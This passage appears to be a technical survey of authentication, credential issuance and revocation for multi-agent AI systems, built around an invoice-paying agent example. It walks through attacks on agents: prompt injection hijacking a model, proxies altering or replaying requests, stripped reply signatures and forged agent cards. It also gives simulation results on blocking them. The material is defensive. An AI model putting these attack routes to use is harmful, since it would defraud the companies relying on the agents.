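- `wth` is a hash of the identity token, so that nobody can attach the proof to a different identity.

The Payer checks the issuer's signature on the identity token and takes the Planner's public key from the token. It uses that key to check the signature on the proof, and then it checks the four fields. If the request contains other tokens, such as one that identifies the person who asked for the payment, the proof must include hashes of those too.

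The audience field does the same job as Lowe's extra name. If the Planner sends a request to the captured Reader, the Reader can't pass the proof on to the Payer, because the proof contains the Reader's address. But the Payer must compare the audience with a company-configured list of its own addresses. If the Payer compares the audience with the address written in the incoming request instead, the Reader can write its own address there and the check will pass.

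The proof token does not cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could change "5,000 euros" to "50,000 euros", or replace the account number, without invalidating the proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that the token gives no protection against an actively malicious intermediary.

The other WIMSE method does give some protection against changes to the request. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) has the sender sign the request itself, which is in HTTP, the format of web requests that agents also use. The signature covers the request's method (its type), path and query, the identity token, the intended audience and a hash of the body. If the proxy changes the amount, the hash no longer matches and the Payer rejects the order. The signature leaves out the host name because proxies often rewrite it. An intermediary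 can also still change any header (an extra line of information at the top of the request) that the signature does not cover.

When more of the message is signed, a gateway that legitimately translates requests into another format breaks the signature. If the gateway signs the new version itself, that signature proves the gateway's identity, not the Planner's, so the company has to trust the gateway again.

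Even with message-level proof, both WIMSE drafts require a protected connection, normally TLS with a check of the server's name, because anyone who can read a proof can try to reuse it. Both drafts are still changing. In July 2026, Kasselman and colleagues described the proof token as traveling in its own header, but the August version moved it to the standard Authorization header. This was partly to keep out bearer tokens, since a request can have only one credential there. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid the receiver from identifying the caller by a bearer token sent alongside the proof, because that would make the check only as strong as the bearer token.

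### Replaying a genuine request

An attacker who copies a valid signed order can try to make the Payer pay twice. A direct TLS connection prevents this because each connection has its own keys and numbers its messages. The exception is early data, an optional feature of TLS 1.3 that lets a returning client put its first request into its opening message. The Payer has not yet contributed a fresh random value at that point, so an attacker may be able to resend the opening message. A service that pays invoices should refuse orders sent as early data.

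Signed messages are more exposed because every proxy can read them and they may end up in a log file. The audience field stops an attacker from using them elsewhere, and the expiry time limits how long they work at the Payer. In Salowey and Sheffer's sample request, that is 300 seconds, which is long enough for software to resend the message. The Payer can also remember the identifiers it has seen and reject repeats. The drafts recommend this but do not require it, partly because it is hard to do across several machines. If the company runs three copies of the Payer with separate memories, an attacker who can choose which copy receives the message can use the same order once at each.

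Salowey and Sheffer therefore do not claim replay protection as a design goal. The Payer's own code has to prevent replays, for example by recording each invoice number in a database that all three copies use and refusing to pay any invoice twice.

### Unsigned replies from a sub-agent

In the running example, the Reader's reply is as sensitive as the Planner's order because it contains the suppliers' bank details. Mutual TLS protects both directions if the two agents connect directly. If they connect through a proxy, the reply needs its own signature. The proof token covers only requests. HTTP signatures can also cover replies. Salowey and Sheffer recommend signing replies but do not require it.

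Suppose the Reader signs its reply but the Planner has not asked for a signature. A captured proxy can delete the signature and change an account number, and under the draft's rules the Planner must accept the result as an ordinary unsigned reply. When an engineer at the July meeting asked whether an attacker could strip optional signatures, Sheffer called it a deployment decision. A later version of the draft added a setting that the Planner can include in its signed request to demand a signed reply. The Planner must then reject any unsigned reply.

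A signed reply also repeats the random identifier of the request it answers. Otherwise a malicious proxy could respond to a question about supplier A with the Reader's signed answer about supplier B.

The setting can cause problems for the many agents that stream their answers as they write them. The server may be unable to sign a streamed or very large reply, and if the Planner has required a signature, the server must then return an error. One solution is to let the Reader stream its progress unsigned and have the Planner fetch the finished result in a separate request that requires a signature.

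### How A2A agents authenticate

Supporters of the A2A protocol include Google, Microsoft and AWS, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* relies on existing web standards for identity checks instead of defining its own. The called agent must authenticate every request, while the calling agent "should" check the called agent's TLS certificate. In standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions.

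An agent's card lists the ways callers may authenticate. The five options are an API key, a standard HTTP method such as a bearer token, OAuth, the login standard OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS. The specification's examples use bearer tokens, as many web services do. So the called agent usually proves its identity with a certificate, while the caller uses a token.

The Planner's proof is weaker than the Payer's. When the Planner calls the Payer, the Payer sends a signature that works only on that connection, while the Planner sends a bearer token, which the Payer then holds in full. The captured Reader also receives the Planner's token when the Planner calls it. If the Payer accepts the same token, the Reader can forward it and order a payment as the Planner, which gives the attacker the result of Lowe's attack without its six messages.

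A token that names its audience prevents this, because the Payer will refuse a token issued for the Reader. It does not help if someone copies the Payer's token from a log and uses it at the Payer. Only a bound token or a client certificate stops that. In an example from the documentation of Certified, a software package for issuing certificates and tokens, an A2A agent requires a client certificate to show who is calling and a separate token to show what that caller may do. The WIMSE proof token could also fit into A2A, since Campbell and Schwenkschuster have asked for it to be registered as a standard HTTP authentication method.

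Checking the called agent's certificate can also fail, because the Planner compares the certificate with the address in the agent card, and that address may be false. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The attacker has a valid certificate for their own address, so the TLS check succeeds. A signature on the card exposes the change only if the Planner already knows which key should have signed it.

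For long tasks, the Planner can give the Reader a web address and disconnect, and the Reader sends its results there when it has finished. The Reader is then the caller and has to prove its identity to the Planner. In the specification's example, it does this with a bearer token that the Planner chose when it registered the address, but including any credential is optional. Ghumare advises using a different token for each registration. If the Planner gave all its sub-agents the same token, a captured Reader could falsely report that the Payer had paid an invoice.

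Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as only a partial solution because it leaves identity decisions to other protocols. Two companies can both follow the specification even if one uses mutual TLS on every connection and the other uses an API key that never changes.

### What the check stops for each kind of compromise

The table assumes that the attacker starts with the Reader, every agent has its own key, and agents check names as well as certificates. The last row covers a captured proxy because message-level proof is meant largely for that case.

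| What the attacker has | What the check stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked model | Connecting to another agent under any name except the Reader's | Anything the Reader's code sends for the model, including false bank details |
| Stolen bearer token | Use at other services, if the token names its audience | Use from anywhere, at any service that accepts it, until it expires or the issuer withdraws it |
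| Stolen bound token, without the private key | New requests with the token | Repeating a captured request before its proof expires, if the receiver does not detect repeats |
| Stolen private key and certificate | Posing as the Planner, Payer or Mailer to anyone, including the Reader; reading recorded TLS traffic | Connecting from anywhere as the Reader |
| Captured host | Posing as another agent to the Planner, Payer or Mailer | Everything the Reader may do, in its own name; reading and changing all it receives |
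| Captured proxy between two agents | With HTTP signatures, changing the signed parts of a request; with mutual TLS that ends at the proxy, nothing | Reading all traffic, repeating requests that the receiver does not recognize as repeats, and changing replies if the caller did not demand a signature |

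## How a new agent or sub-agent gets its first credential

Both agents need a private key and a certificate before they can complete a mutual TLS handshake. The Payer has neither when the company first starts it. Any program can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, but a certificate is harder to get. When the issuer receives a request to certify a public key under the name "Payer", it must determine whether the request came from the Payer or from a captured Reader.

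If the company installed a password on the Payer's machine for requesting the certificate, anyone who copied the password could request the certificate too, and the company would still have to deliver a password safely to every new agent. An agent has to prove something about itself before it has anything to prove it with, which engineers call the bootstrapping problem.

All the solutions rely on a party that already knows something about the new agent. This party may be the platform that started it, the agent that created it, the owner of an internet domain or registry, or the maker of the chip it runs on. An attacker who controls that party can get valid credentials in other agents' names without breaking any cryptography.

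### Attestation by the platform

SPIFFE is the most widely used open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://company.example/payer`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, which covers the systems that rely on the same issuer.

SPIRE has a central server, which is the issuer, and a helper program on every machine. (The project calls the helper a "SPIRE Agent", although it involves no AI.) The helper collects evidence about what is running and where, which is known as attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two stages, one for the machine and one for the program. On a virtual machine rented from Amazon, the first stage works like this:

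1. The helper gets an identity document for the machine from Amazon.
2. The helper sends the document to the SPIRE server over a TLS connection. It recognizes the server by a certificate that the company installed in advance.
3. The server asks Amazon whether the document is valid, and may look up more about the machine, such as its tags.
4. The server issues the helper its own certificate and sends it the registration entries for that machine. An administrator writes these entries beforehand, and each one assigns a name to any program with certain properties.
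5. The helper requests certificates for those names and stores them until a program asks for one.

The second stage begins when the Payer starts and requests an identity from the helper without presenting a credential. The helper queries the kernel, the core of the operating system, to identify the calling process, then looks up that process's properties, which SPIRE calls selectors. They may include the user account, the file path, or the service account, a name that the container-management system Kubernetes gives to a program. A technical guide by the vendor Evertrust also lists the digest of the container image, a hash of the packaged program. If the properties match the entry for "payer", the helper gives the process that certificate and its private key.

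The Payer needs no initial secret because the kernel identifies it. But *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) points out that the helper and the agent must run on the same machine, because the helper's interface has no authentication by design.

A hijacked model cannot obtain another agent's certificate, because injected text cannot change the process's service account or image. An attacker who controls the Reader's process can obtain only the Reader's certificate. An attacker who takes over the kernel can disguise any process as another and read every key the helper has stored. The server limits the damage by sending each helper only the entries for its own machine. If the company runs the Payer on a different machine and registers it only there, an attacker who captures the Reader's machine does not get the Payer's certificate. An attacker who captures the SPIRE server can still obtain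 every agent's certificate.

The administrator's entries can also be too loose. For example, if the Payer's entry requires only the service account "payer", anyone allowed to start a container under that account can run their own code and receive the Payer's certificate. Adding the image digest to the entry prevents this, but someone has to update the entry with every new release.

On machines that no cloud provider can identify, SPIRE can use a join token, a one-time password that the server generates and an administrator gives to the helper. A thief who uses the token before the helper does would get in, but the helper's attempt would then fail, which might alert the administrator.

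In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), Ni and Liu of Huawei propose a credential that contains the names and public keys of both the agent and its owner, which may be a person, a hardware device or an automated policy program. The owner signs each credential request from the agent before the issuer acts on it, so a compromised sub-agent could not obtain new credentials alone. But a rogue agent might persuade a human owner to approve a request, and an owner that approves requests for many machines is itself a valuable target for attackers.

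Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, lists similar services from the large cloud providers: Amazon's EKS Pod Identity, Microsoft's Entra Workload ID and Google's Workload Identity Federation for GKE. Each gives a program short-lived cloud credentials based on its Kubernetes service account, so nobody has to store a permanent key in the program. The identity is only as specific as the service account, so if the company runs all four agents under the default account, Amazon or Google cannot tell the Reader from the Payer. Podala Narasimha recommends one service account per agent, and no account token in the isolated environments where agents run code they have written.

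### Sub-agents that share a process

SPIRE identifies programs by process, but many sub-agents are not separate processes. Schifter describes roughly twenty specialist sub-agents at Eon that run inside one service. Such a sub-agent is a set of instructions and a conversation history, perhaps with its own thread.

If the company ran all four agents in one process, the kernel would see a single caller, so SPIRE would give all four the same certificate. A programmer could still generate four key pairs and make the Payer's code require a signature from the Planner's code, but all four private keys would be in the same memory. An attacker who used a flaw in the Reader's web-page software to run code in that process could read the Planner's key and sign as the Planner. They could also skip the check and call the payment function directly, or take the bank credential from memory.

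The signatures would not help against a hijacked model either. The model does not hold a key, so ordinary code chooses which key signs each message, and to do that it must already know which sub-agent sent the message. If the code gets the sender wrong, it signs with the wrong key and the check still passes, so the signature adds nothing to the code's own identification of the sender.

The program can defend against a hijacked model more simply by recording which conversation produced each tool request and giving each conversation only its own tools. If the Reader's conversation has no payment tool, injected text cannot make the Reader pay anyone directly. This policy check is ordinary code and needs no keys. It fails if the attacker can run code in the process, because they can then change the record or the check.

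For an identity check between two sub-agents to mean something, neither should be able to read the other's keys, and something outside both must be able to tell them apart. A company can achieve this to different degrees:

- **Separate processes** have separate memory, but if they run under the same user account, one can often read the other's files and sometimes its memory. They need different accounts, which also gives SPIRE a property to distinguish them by.
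- **Separate containers** also have their own files and can have their own service accounts. They still share the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha warns that a single kernel flaw can be enough to break out of a container.
- **Isolated containers** put another layer in between. The software gVisor handles a container's requests to the kernel in a separate program, while Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.
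- **Separate machines**, as in the running example, also limit which identities the SPIRE server sends to each one.

More isolated environments generally start more slowly, which matters if an orchestrator creates sub-agents all day. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox keeps a pool of environments running so that a new session can use one immediately. Podala Narasimha does not measure the overhead of any of this.

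Some sub-agents can share an environment. If the Planner starts three Readers for three suppliers and they share a process, an attacker who captures one captures all three and can falsify all three reports, but gains no new kind of access. The Reader and the Payer should run in separate environments because the Reader reads text from strangers and the Payer can spend money.

### Credentials from a parent agent

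A parent agent can also issue the credential, since it knows which sub-agents it has created. Prakash proposes this for short-lived sub-agents in *AIP* (2026), a design for an agent identity protocol. Suppose the Planner needs a helper to check one supplier's invoices:

1. The Planner generates a key pair for the new sub-agent.
2. The sub-agent's name is its public key, so nobody needs a certificate to connect the name to the key.
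3. The Planner signs a grant that contains this name, a short list of permitted actions and an expiry time, typically a few minutes away.
4. The sub-agent uses the key and the grant to do its work, and both become useless when the grant expires.

A server that trusts the Planner can check the grant without contacting an issuer. Prakash's design also lets the sub-agent pass on a narrower grant.

This method relies entirely on the parent. If an attacker captures the Planner, they can create as many sub-agents as they like and give each one any authority the Planner may delegate. The narrowing rule prevents a child from having more authority than its parent, but in the example the Planner may order payments, so its children could too. Children created just before the company discovers the attack keep working until their grants expire. Prakash recommends grant lifetimes of less than an hour and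 has no working mechanism for withdrawing them sooner.

An attacker may influence a grant even without capturing the host. Ordinary code signs the grant, but if the Planner's model chooses the permitted actions, injected text can make it request too many. The company can prevent this by having the code choose from a fixed list of roles instead.

The Planner also has its children's private keys because it generated them, so a request logged as the invoice checker's could have come from the Planner. It would be better for the child to generate its own key pair and send only the public key. The Planner must then be sure that the public key came from that child, which is easy if it started the child's process and has a private channel to it.

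AIP does not yet provide mutual authentication for these short-lived sub-agents. Version 1 uses ordinary TLS to authenticate agents that have an internet domain, and Prakash defers agents named by their keys to version 2. A sub-agent can therefore show its grant to a server, but the protocol does not specify how two sub-agents should authenticate each other.

### Whether certificates are too slow for short-lived agents

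By contrast, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats agents as workloads, so it applies existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. It calls the full set of functions the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), and the working group's version is named draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

Each layer of the AIMS stack depends on the layers below it. The bottom layer gives every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the agent's identity and may be a SPIFFE name. The second layer is a credential tied to a key, with an expiry time. The third issues and replaces these credentials automatically. Authentication and authorization come next, followed by monitoring, policy and compliance. The monitoring rules require tamper-evident audit records.

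An agent's first credential comes from the provisioning layer. Before issuing it, the system assesses the agent's "posture", the draft's term for signals about the agent and its environment. These could be hardware evidence, a software measurement, information from the platform that started the agent, or a statement from the operator. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, which name it contains and how long it lasts. The draft does not require any particular kind of evidence, so one company could check the hardware and another could accept an operator's word, and both would be following it.

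Prakash argues that SPIFFE, which AIMS uses as its main example, does not suit agents because it needs dedicated servers, does not connect an identity used for MCP tools to one used in A2A, and takes too long to issue certificates for short-lived agents. Prakash also criticizes the first version of AIMS because its authorization section was only a "to do" note. By July 2026, the draft had a long authorization section based on OAuth.

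The claim about speed is the most important one for short-lived sub-agents, but Prakash measures only AIP, not SPIRE. In ten runs on one machine, an orchestrator using Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated a task to a specialist. Creating the first token and adding the delegation took 0.9 milliseconds on average. All of AIP's work took 2.35 milliseconds, while the whole task took 2,749 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. A certificate that took 100 milliseconds to issue would have added less than 4% to that time. The delay would matter more for an orchestrator that starts hundreds of sub-agents one after another.

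SPIRE's design also avoids much of the delay. According to SPIFFE, the helper requests certificates for registered names before any program asks for them, so a new Reader would wait for the local check of its process but not for the server.

However, this saves time only when sub-agents can share a name. If the Planner starts ten Readers from the same container image under the same service account, all ten match one registration entry and receive the same name. To give each its own name, the company would need ten entries with distinguishing properties, and the server would have to sign ten certificates, so registration and signing would delay each new sub-agent.

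The choice depends mainly on whether each sub-agent needs its own name. A shared name, like a shared token, makes it hard to tell sub-agents apart in logs or revoke one sub-agent's access without affecting the others. With AIP, each Reader has a name, but the Planner determines what that name means. A company could combine the two approaches by giving the Planner a SPIRE certificate and letting it sign grants for sub-agents that run for a few minutes.

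For longer-lived agents, the obstacle may be a lack of authority rather than speed. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an exploratory draft that builds on AIMS, Carleton describes platforms that host many agents for each customer. An employee creates an agent for a project or a chat channel, and it may last for months. That employee usually has no authority to set up the agent's access to other services, so in practice nobody issues it a separate credential, and all the customer's agents share one. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft does not represent the company's position.

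### Domains, agent cards and registries

When the Planner uses an agent that another company runs on machines the Planner cannot inspect, the evidence of that agent's identity usually starts with an internet domain. An A2A agent publishes its card at a standard address on its operator's domain, and TLS shows that the card came from there. The Planner therefore has to trust whoever controls the domain and the web server, as well as the certificate authorities that web browsers trust. An attacker who can write to that server can replace the card and send the Planner's tasks elsewhere.

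The card's optional signature can add evidence that does not depend on the web server. The operator first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that everyone computes the same hash. The operator then signs the result and attaches the signature with a key identifier and, optionally, an address for fetching the public key. Because the signature stays with the card, it also protects copies in a cache or catalogue, which TLS does not.

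As in the shadowing attack described earlier, the signature helps only if the Planner can identify the right key. A forged card can include the address of the attacker's key, and the card passes the signature check if the Planner's code fetches the key from there. The orchestrator Bernstein publishes its card and the keys for checking it under the same address, so anyone who takes over that server could replace both. To protect against a captured server, the Planner needs to get the key from another source, such as a contract, an earlier exchange or a registry.

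An attacker may also remove a card's signature. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the A2A specification recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present, so a client that follows only this advice accepts a card whose signature has been deleted. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verifying are both off by default, according to its *Card Signing* page, but once a developer turns verification on, the client rejects unsigned cards. It also checks cards that come from a registry or a local copy. The developer supplies a list of permitted signature methods and the code that finds the right key. A card can have several signatures, and AG2 accepts it if one is valid, so an operator can change keys without cutting off clients that know only the old one.

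AIP uses a similar document for agents with a domain name. The agent signs the document with its own key, which Prakash says exposes a forgery even if an attacker takes over the domain. As with agent cards, this is true only if the verifier already knows the agent's key.

A registry could tell clients which keys to trust, but A2A does not define one. Ghumare notes that the specification mentions curated catalogues and leaves the choice to developers. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a Global Agent Registry that issues each agent an identity card recording four things:

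- The developer, whose signing key the registry has enrolled.
- The code package, through a hash of the code or container image.
- The operator, a person who has logged in through a service such as Google or GitHub.
- The context, such as the customer account and region in which the agent runs.

The card also sets the maximum permissions an agent can ever have. A parent agent can issue cards to its children with a subset of its own permissions, and revoking the parent's card invalidates theirs. To get a false card through the registry's normal process, an attacker would need the developer's key, a matching code package and a valid operator login. But the registry signs the finished card, so an attacker with the registry's root key could forge one for any agent, and at least the clients that check only that signature would accept it. InterSAGE is a position paper and reports no performance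 or security measurements. Zou and colleagues leave open whether the registry would be run by one organization, by several, or on a distributed ledger.

### Hardware evidence and measurements of the model

SPIRE's evidence comes from the machine's own kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can forge it. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including the kernel, cannot read. The processor can sign a report containing a hash of the code it loaded there, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An issuer that checks this report has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead of the kernel. An attacker who extracted such a signing key could sign a false report for any code.

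Zou and colleagues use this protection for the agent's private key in the highest of three tiers. The lower tiers keep the key in the operating system's key store or, for testing, in a file that only one user account can read. In all three tiers, separate software signs on the agent's behalf, so the agent's code never receives the key.

Segat describes an experimental add-on that can strengthen SPIRE by connecting it to Keylime, an open-source tool that uses a machine's security chip to check what software started on it. With the add-on, SPIRE issues identities on a machine only if the machine passes Keylime's check.

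A hash of the program still leaves out much of what determines an agent's behavior. The same program can act differently with a different model or instructions, and it may load both from outside the package. The attack on the Payer's configuration described earlier exploited this gap.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* is designed to close this gap between organizations. The issuer writes the approved model and tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) into the agent's identity token. With each request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares it with the token. If someone added a line to the instructions, the hash would differ and the receiver would refuse the request.

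The developers tested these checks in a simulation with five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each attack up to 75 times. In the table, the first figure is how often the attack failed with no defenses, usually because the model refused. The second is how often it failed in the first set of runs that included the checks.

| Attack | Stopped without defenses | Stopped with the checks |
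|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 79% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

The 100% figures mainly show that the comparisons work. In the simulation, the checking code ran in the same process as everything else and read the agent's settings directly, without signed reports. It compared tools by module and function name, so an altered function that kept its name would probably pass. In a real deployment, the host would write the report, and the developers acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. Producing the report inside a trusted execution environment would make falsifying it harder. But if the agent uses a model through a provider's online service, the host can confirm only which model it requested, not which one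 answered.

The checks did not affect prompt injection because they cover what the operator loaded, not what the model reads afterwards. When the Reader opens a web page with hidden instructions, its program, model, tools and system prompt are still the approved ones, so the report is accurate and the receiver accepts it. Measuring more often would not change this. The host could hash the web page too, but nobody could have approved that hash in advance, because the Reader's job is to read pages that nobody in the company has seen.

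### Agents from another company

Suppose a supplier has its own agent, the Biller, which sends invoices directly to the Planner. The Biller's certificate comes from the supplier's issuer, whose public key the company's agents do not have. The two companies can exchange their issuers' public keys so that each accepts the other's certificates. SPIRE supports this kind of federation between trust domains, and ATI uses the same method.

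The company must limit each issuer to its own organization's names, or the supplier's issuer could certify an agent as the company's own Planner. ATI requires the issuer to match the organization named in the certificate. In the simulation, this check stopped every attempt to use a certificate that broke the rule. Without the check, 75% of attempts still failed because the models refused. Despite this rule, an attacker who captures the supplier's issuer can create a false Biller with a valid certificate.

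Segat compares ways to set up this trust. With workload identity federation, which Google introduced in 2021 and other cloud providers have adopted, the Biller presents its credential to the company's token service. The service fetches the supplier's public keys, checks the credential, and returns a token that works with the company's systems. The company can decide centrally what access each foreign agent gets, but an administrator has to register every supplier's issuer by hand. With OpenID Federation, companies rely on a common authority that vouches for intermediate authorities, which vouch for individual members. Two members that already trust the common authority can then deal with each other without registering with each other first.

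Segat considers SPIRE the most promising basis for agents that meet unexpectedly, but thinks it needs three additions. A token service should translate foreign credentials, and remote attestation should let a company check a specific foreign agent instead of trusting everything in that agent's domain. A shared ledger should list the issuers in the federation, so that no single operator controls the list.

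Carleton has a narrower solution for agents on a hosting platform. The platform runs a separate issuer for each customer, and the customer's administrator registers it once with an outside service, such as an online document store. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing the agent's permanent identifier and properties such as its team or role. The service exchanges the statement for an access token, even if it has never seen that agent. The administrator decides in advance which properties grant which permissions, so employees can create agents without asking for new credentials.

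The service then relies on the platform for all information about the agent. Attackers who control a customer's issuer can invent agents with whichever properties give the most access, but separate issuers prevent them from doing this for other customers. For now, the signed statement is a bearer credential, which expires after 300 seconds in Carleton's example. When the customer retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The service isn't notified, so the agent keeps its access until its last statement and last access token expire.

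## Storing, renewing and revoking agents' keys

An attacker who copies an agent's private key and certificate can pose as that agent until the certificate expires or the other agents stop accepting it. The company can make the key harder to copy and limit how long a copy works, but neither measure removes an attacker who is still on the agent's machine.

### Where the private key is kept

The rule that a model must not have access to its agent's credentials also covers the credentials the agent needs for tools and services. Kasselman and colleagues do not prescribe how to enforce this. The developer has to keep the credentials out of the model's instructions and beyond the reach of its tools. This is hard with coding agents, because a tool that runs arbitrary commands can usually print any file its user account can open.

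A separate signing process, running under a different user account, keeps the key away from both the model and the agent's own code. When the Planner opens a TLS connection to the Payer, the two programs work together as follows:

1. The Planner's code runs the handshake up to the point where it needs a signature.
2. It sends the hash of the transcript to the signing process over a local channel.
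3. The signing process asks the kernel which program is calling, and signs the hash if it is the Planner.
4. The Planner's code receives the signature and completes the handshake.

An attacker who takes over the Planner's program cannot copy the key, because the key never enters that program's memory. Taking over the kernel would still let an attacker copy it, unless the key is stored in hardware that never releases it, such as a trusted platform module (a chip on the motherboard) or a hardware security module (a separate device). Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but do not require it.

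By default, SPIRE exposes the key to the agent's program. The helper on each machine generates the key and passes it to the program over a local socket (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*). A company can instead run a proxy such as Envoy beside the agent to collect the key and open mutual TLS connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy can also attach a bearer credential, such as the Payer's bank token, to outgoing requests. It should attach the token only to requests to the bank's address, or a hijacked model could have the token sent elsewhere.

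### Signing whatever the agent requests

If injected text hijacks the Planner's model and makes it order a payment of 5,000 euros to the attacker's account, the Planner's code passes the order on. The signing process produces a valid signature because the request came from the right program, so the attacker has used the key without stealing it.

Better hardware does not stop a harmful action that takes a permitted form. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes restricting a model's output to permitted forms of action and enforcing the restriction inside a trusted execution environment. Sharma acknowledges that such a harmful action would still go through, with a clean compliance record, because the hardware "secures the pipeline mechanics, not the semantic payload". A signing process that receives the full request instead of a hash could refuse unknown recipients or very large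 amounts, but a plausible false account number would still get through.

Isolation does help once the company regains control of the machine, because an attacker who could use the key but not copy it can no longer make new signatures. They can still use any signatures they collected in advance, but with the WIMSE proof token, these stop working when the agent's identity token expires.

### How long a stolen credential works

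If an attacker copies a credential with lifetime L at a random moment in its life, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the copy works for L/2 on average and L at most. The average is 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate and 2.5 minutes for a five-minute one.

In practice a thief usually gets more time, because agents renew credentials before they expire. If an agent renews halfway through the lifetime L, the credential it is using always has at least L/2 left, and 3L/4 on average, which is 45 minutes for a one-hour certificate.

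Revocation, which means cancelling a credential early, helps only if it takes effect before the credential would have expired. Suppose a thief steals a one-hour certificate with 45 minutes left. If the company needs 20 minutes to notice the theft and revoke the certificate, the thief can use it for 20 minutes instead of 45. A five-minute certificate would expire before the company could revoke it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for SPIRE's certificates and five minutes for its signed tokens, which are bearer credentials.

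Shorter certificate lifetimes increase the issuer's work. If 10,000 agents renew one-hour certificates halfway through their lifetime, the issuer signs about 5.6 certificates a second. With five-minute certificates, the rate rises to about 67 a second. SPIRE's default limit is 500 signing requests a second from a single network address, so the load is manageable even if all the requests come through one address.

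Issuer outages are a more serious problem. An agent that renews its certificate halfway through its lifetime can keep working for at least the other half after the issuer fails. If certificates last an hour, that gives the company 30 minutes to repair the issuer, but if they last five minutes, it has only two and a half. If the outage outlasts the helpers' own certificates, every machine has to prove its identity again. By default, SPIRE accepts one such attempt a second from each IP address, so a thousand machines behind one load balancer would need about 17 minutes, unless the company configures the server to recognize their real addresses.

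Short-lived certificates also require accurate clocks. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a guide to running SPIRE on several redundant servers, warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that all its peers reject. With five-minute certificates, an error of a few minutes could have the same effect.

### Renewal on a captured host

Expiry stops a thief who has a copy of the key but no access to the machine. An attacker who controls the Reader's machine gets each new certificate when the Reader does, because the helper delivers the new key to the Reader's process and the attacker reads it from memory. If the key is in a hardware module, the attacker keeps requesting signatures. Shortening the lifetime from an hour to five minutes makes no difference to this attacker.

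The helper's own certificate can have the same weakness. Vega explains that some ways of attesting a machine, such as a join token, are safe to use only once, so SPIRE lets helpers renew their certificates without repeating the check. An attacker who captures a machine attested this way could remain in the system for months without presenting new evidence.

In 2016, Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and Luke Garratt formally defined recovery from this situation and called it post-compromise security. A protocol has this property if the Payer can again be sure it is talking to the Planner after an attacker has had access to the Planner's secrets. They showed that recovery is impossible if the attacker has copied the Planner's long-term key and the protocol carries nothing over between sessions, because the attacker can then perform every calculation the Planner can. However, they found two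 situations in which recovery is possible.

In the first case, the attacker could use the key for a while but never copied it, for example because a hardware module held it. The protocol recovers if each signature has to cover a fresh random number from the other party. Otherwise, the attacker can collect a signature during the compromise and use it later. One proposal for TLS 1.3 had this flaw because servers would have signed temporary keys in advance. The final version avoids it in a full handshake, where each signature covers the handshake so far, including the other party's random number. But TLS 1.3 also lets a client resume an earlier session with a stored secret for up to seven days, without signing again. An attacker who copies that secret from the Planner may be able to reconnect as the Planner after its certificate has expired, so a company may want to turn off resumption between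 agents.

In the second case, the attacker copied everything, but the two parties mix a secret from each session into the next one. If they complete a single session without the attacker interfering, the attacker no longer has the current secret. The messaging app Signal works on this principle. Protocols differ in how quickly they recover, and *How fast do you heal?* (Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues) measures this by the number of messages exposed before the channel is secure again. This approach suits agents less well, because a sub-agent that runs for five minutes has no earlier session to build on, and several copies of the Payer would all have to keep the same changing secret.

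Neither method works while the attacker is still on the machine. To remove the attacker, the company can make renewal depend on a fresh check or give the agent new keys that the attacker cannot reach.

Kasselman and colleagues want the system to assess an agent at every renewal as well as at first issuance. This removes an attacker only if the check can detect them. SPIRE's usual check of the user account and file path would pass, because the attacker is inside the right process. Hardware evidence can reveal replaced software on the machine, but it may miss code injected into a running program. Hardware checks are also slower. Sharma estimates at least 200 milliseconds for each and, in a healthcare example, reuses each result for 60 seconds. Even without reuse, 67 renewals a second at 200 milliseconds each would mean only about 13 checks in progress at a time.

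To give the Reader new keys, the company can start it from its approved image on a clean machine and shut out the old machine. SPIRE has two commands for shutting out a machine. The "evict" command cancels the machine's attestation but lets it attest again. A captured virtual machine rented from Amazon would probably pass, because its identity document is still genuine. The "ban" command prevents the machine from attesting again. Either way, certificates the attacker has already taken remain valid until they expire.

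Regularly replacing an agent's environment and keys can remove an attacker whom nobody has noticed. If the company gives the Reader a new environment and new keys for every task, an attacker has to break in again each time. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a similar principle for permissions, zero standing privilege, under which an agent gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends. Replacement does not undo changes the attacker made outside the environment, such as a false account number in the supplier table.

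### Ways to revoke a credential

The main difficulty in revocation is informing the programs that accept the credential. A receiver needs only the issuer's public key to check a certificate, so it does not normally contact the issuer and will not notice that the company has revoked the certificate. The table compares the main solutions.

| Method | What the receiver does | How long the credential still works after the company acts | Main weakness |
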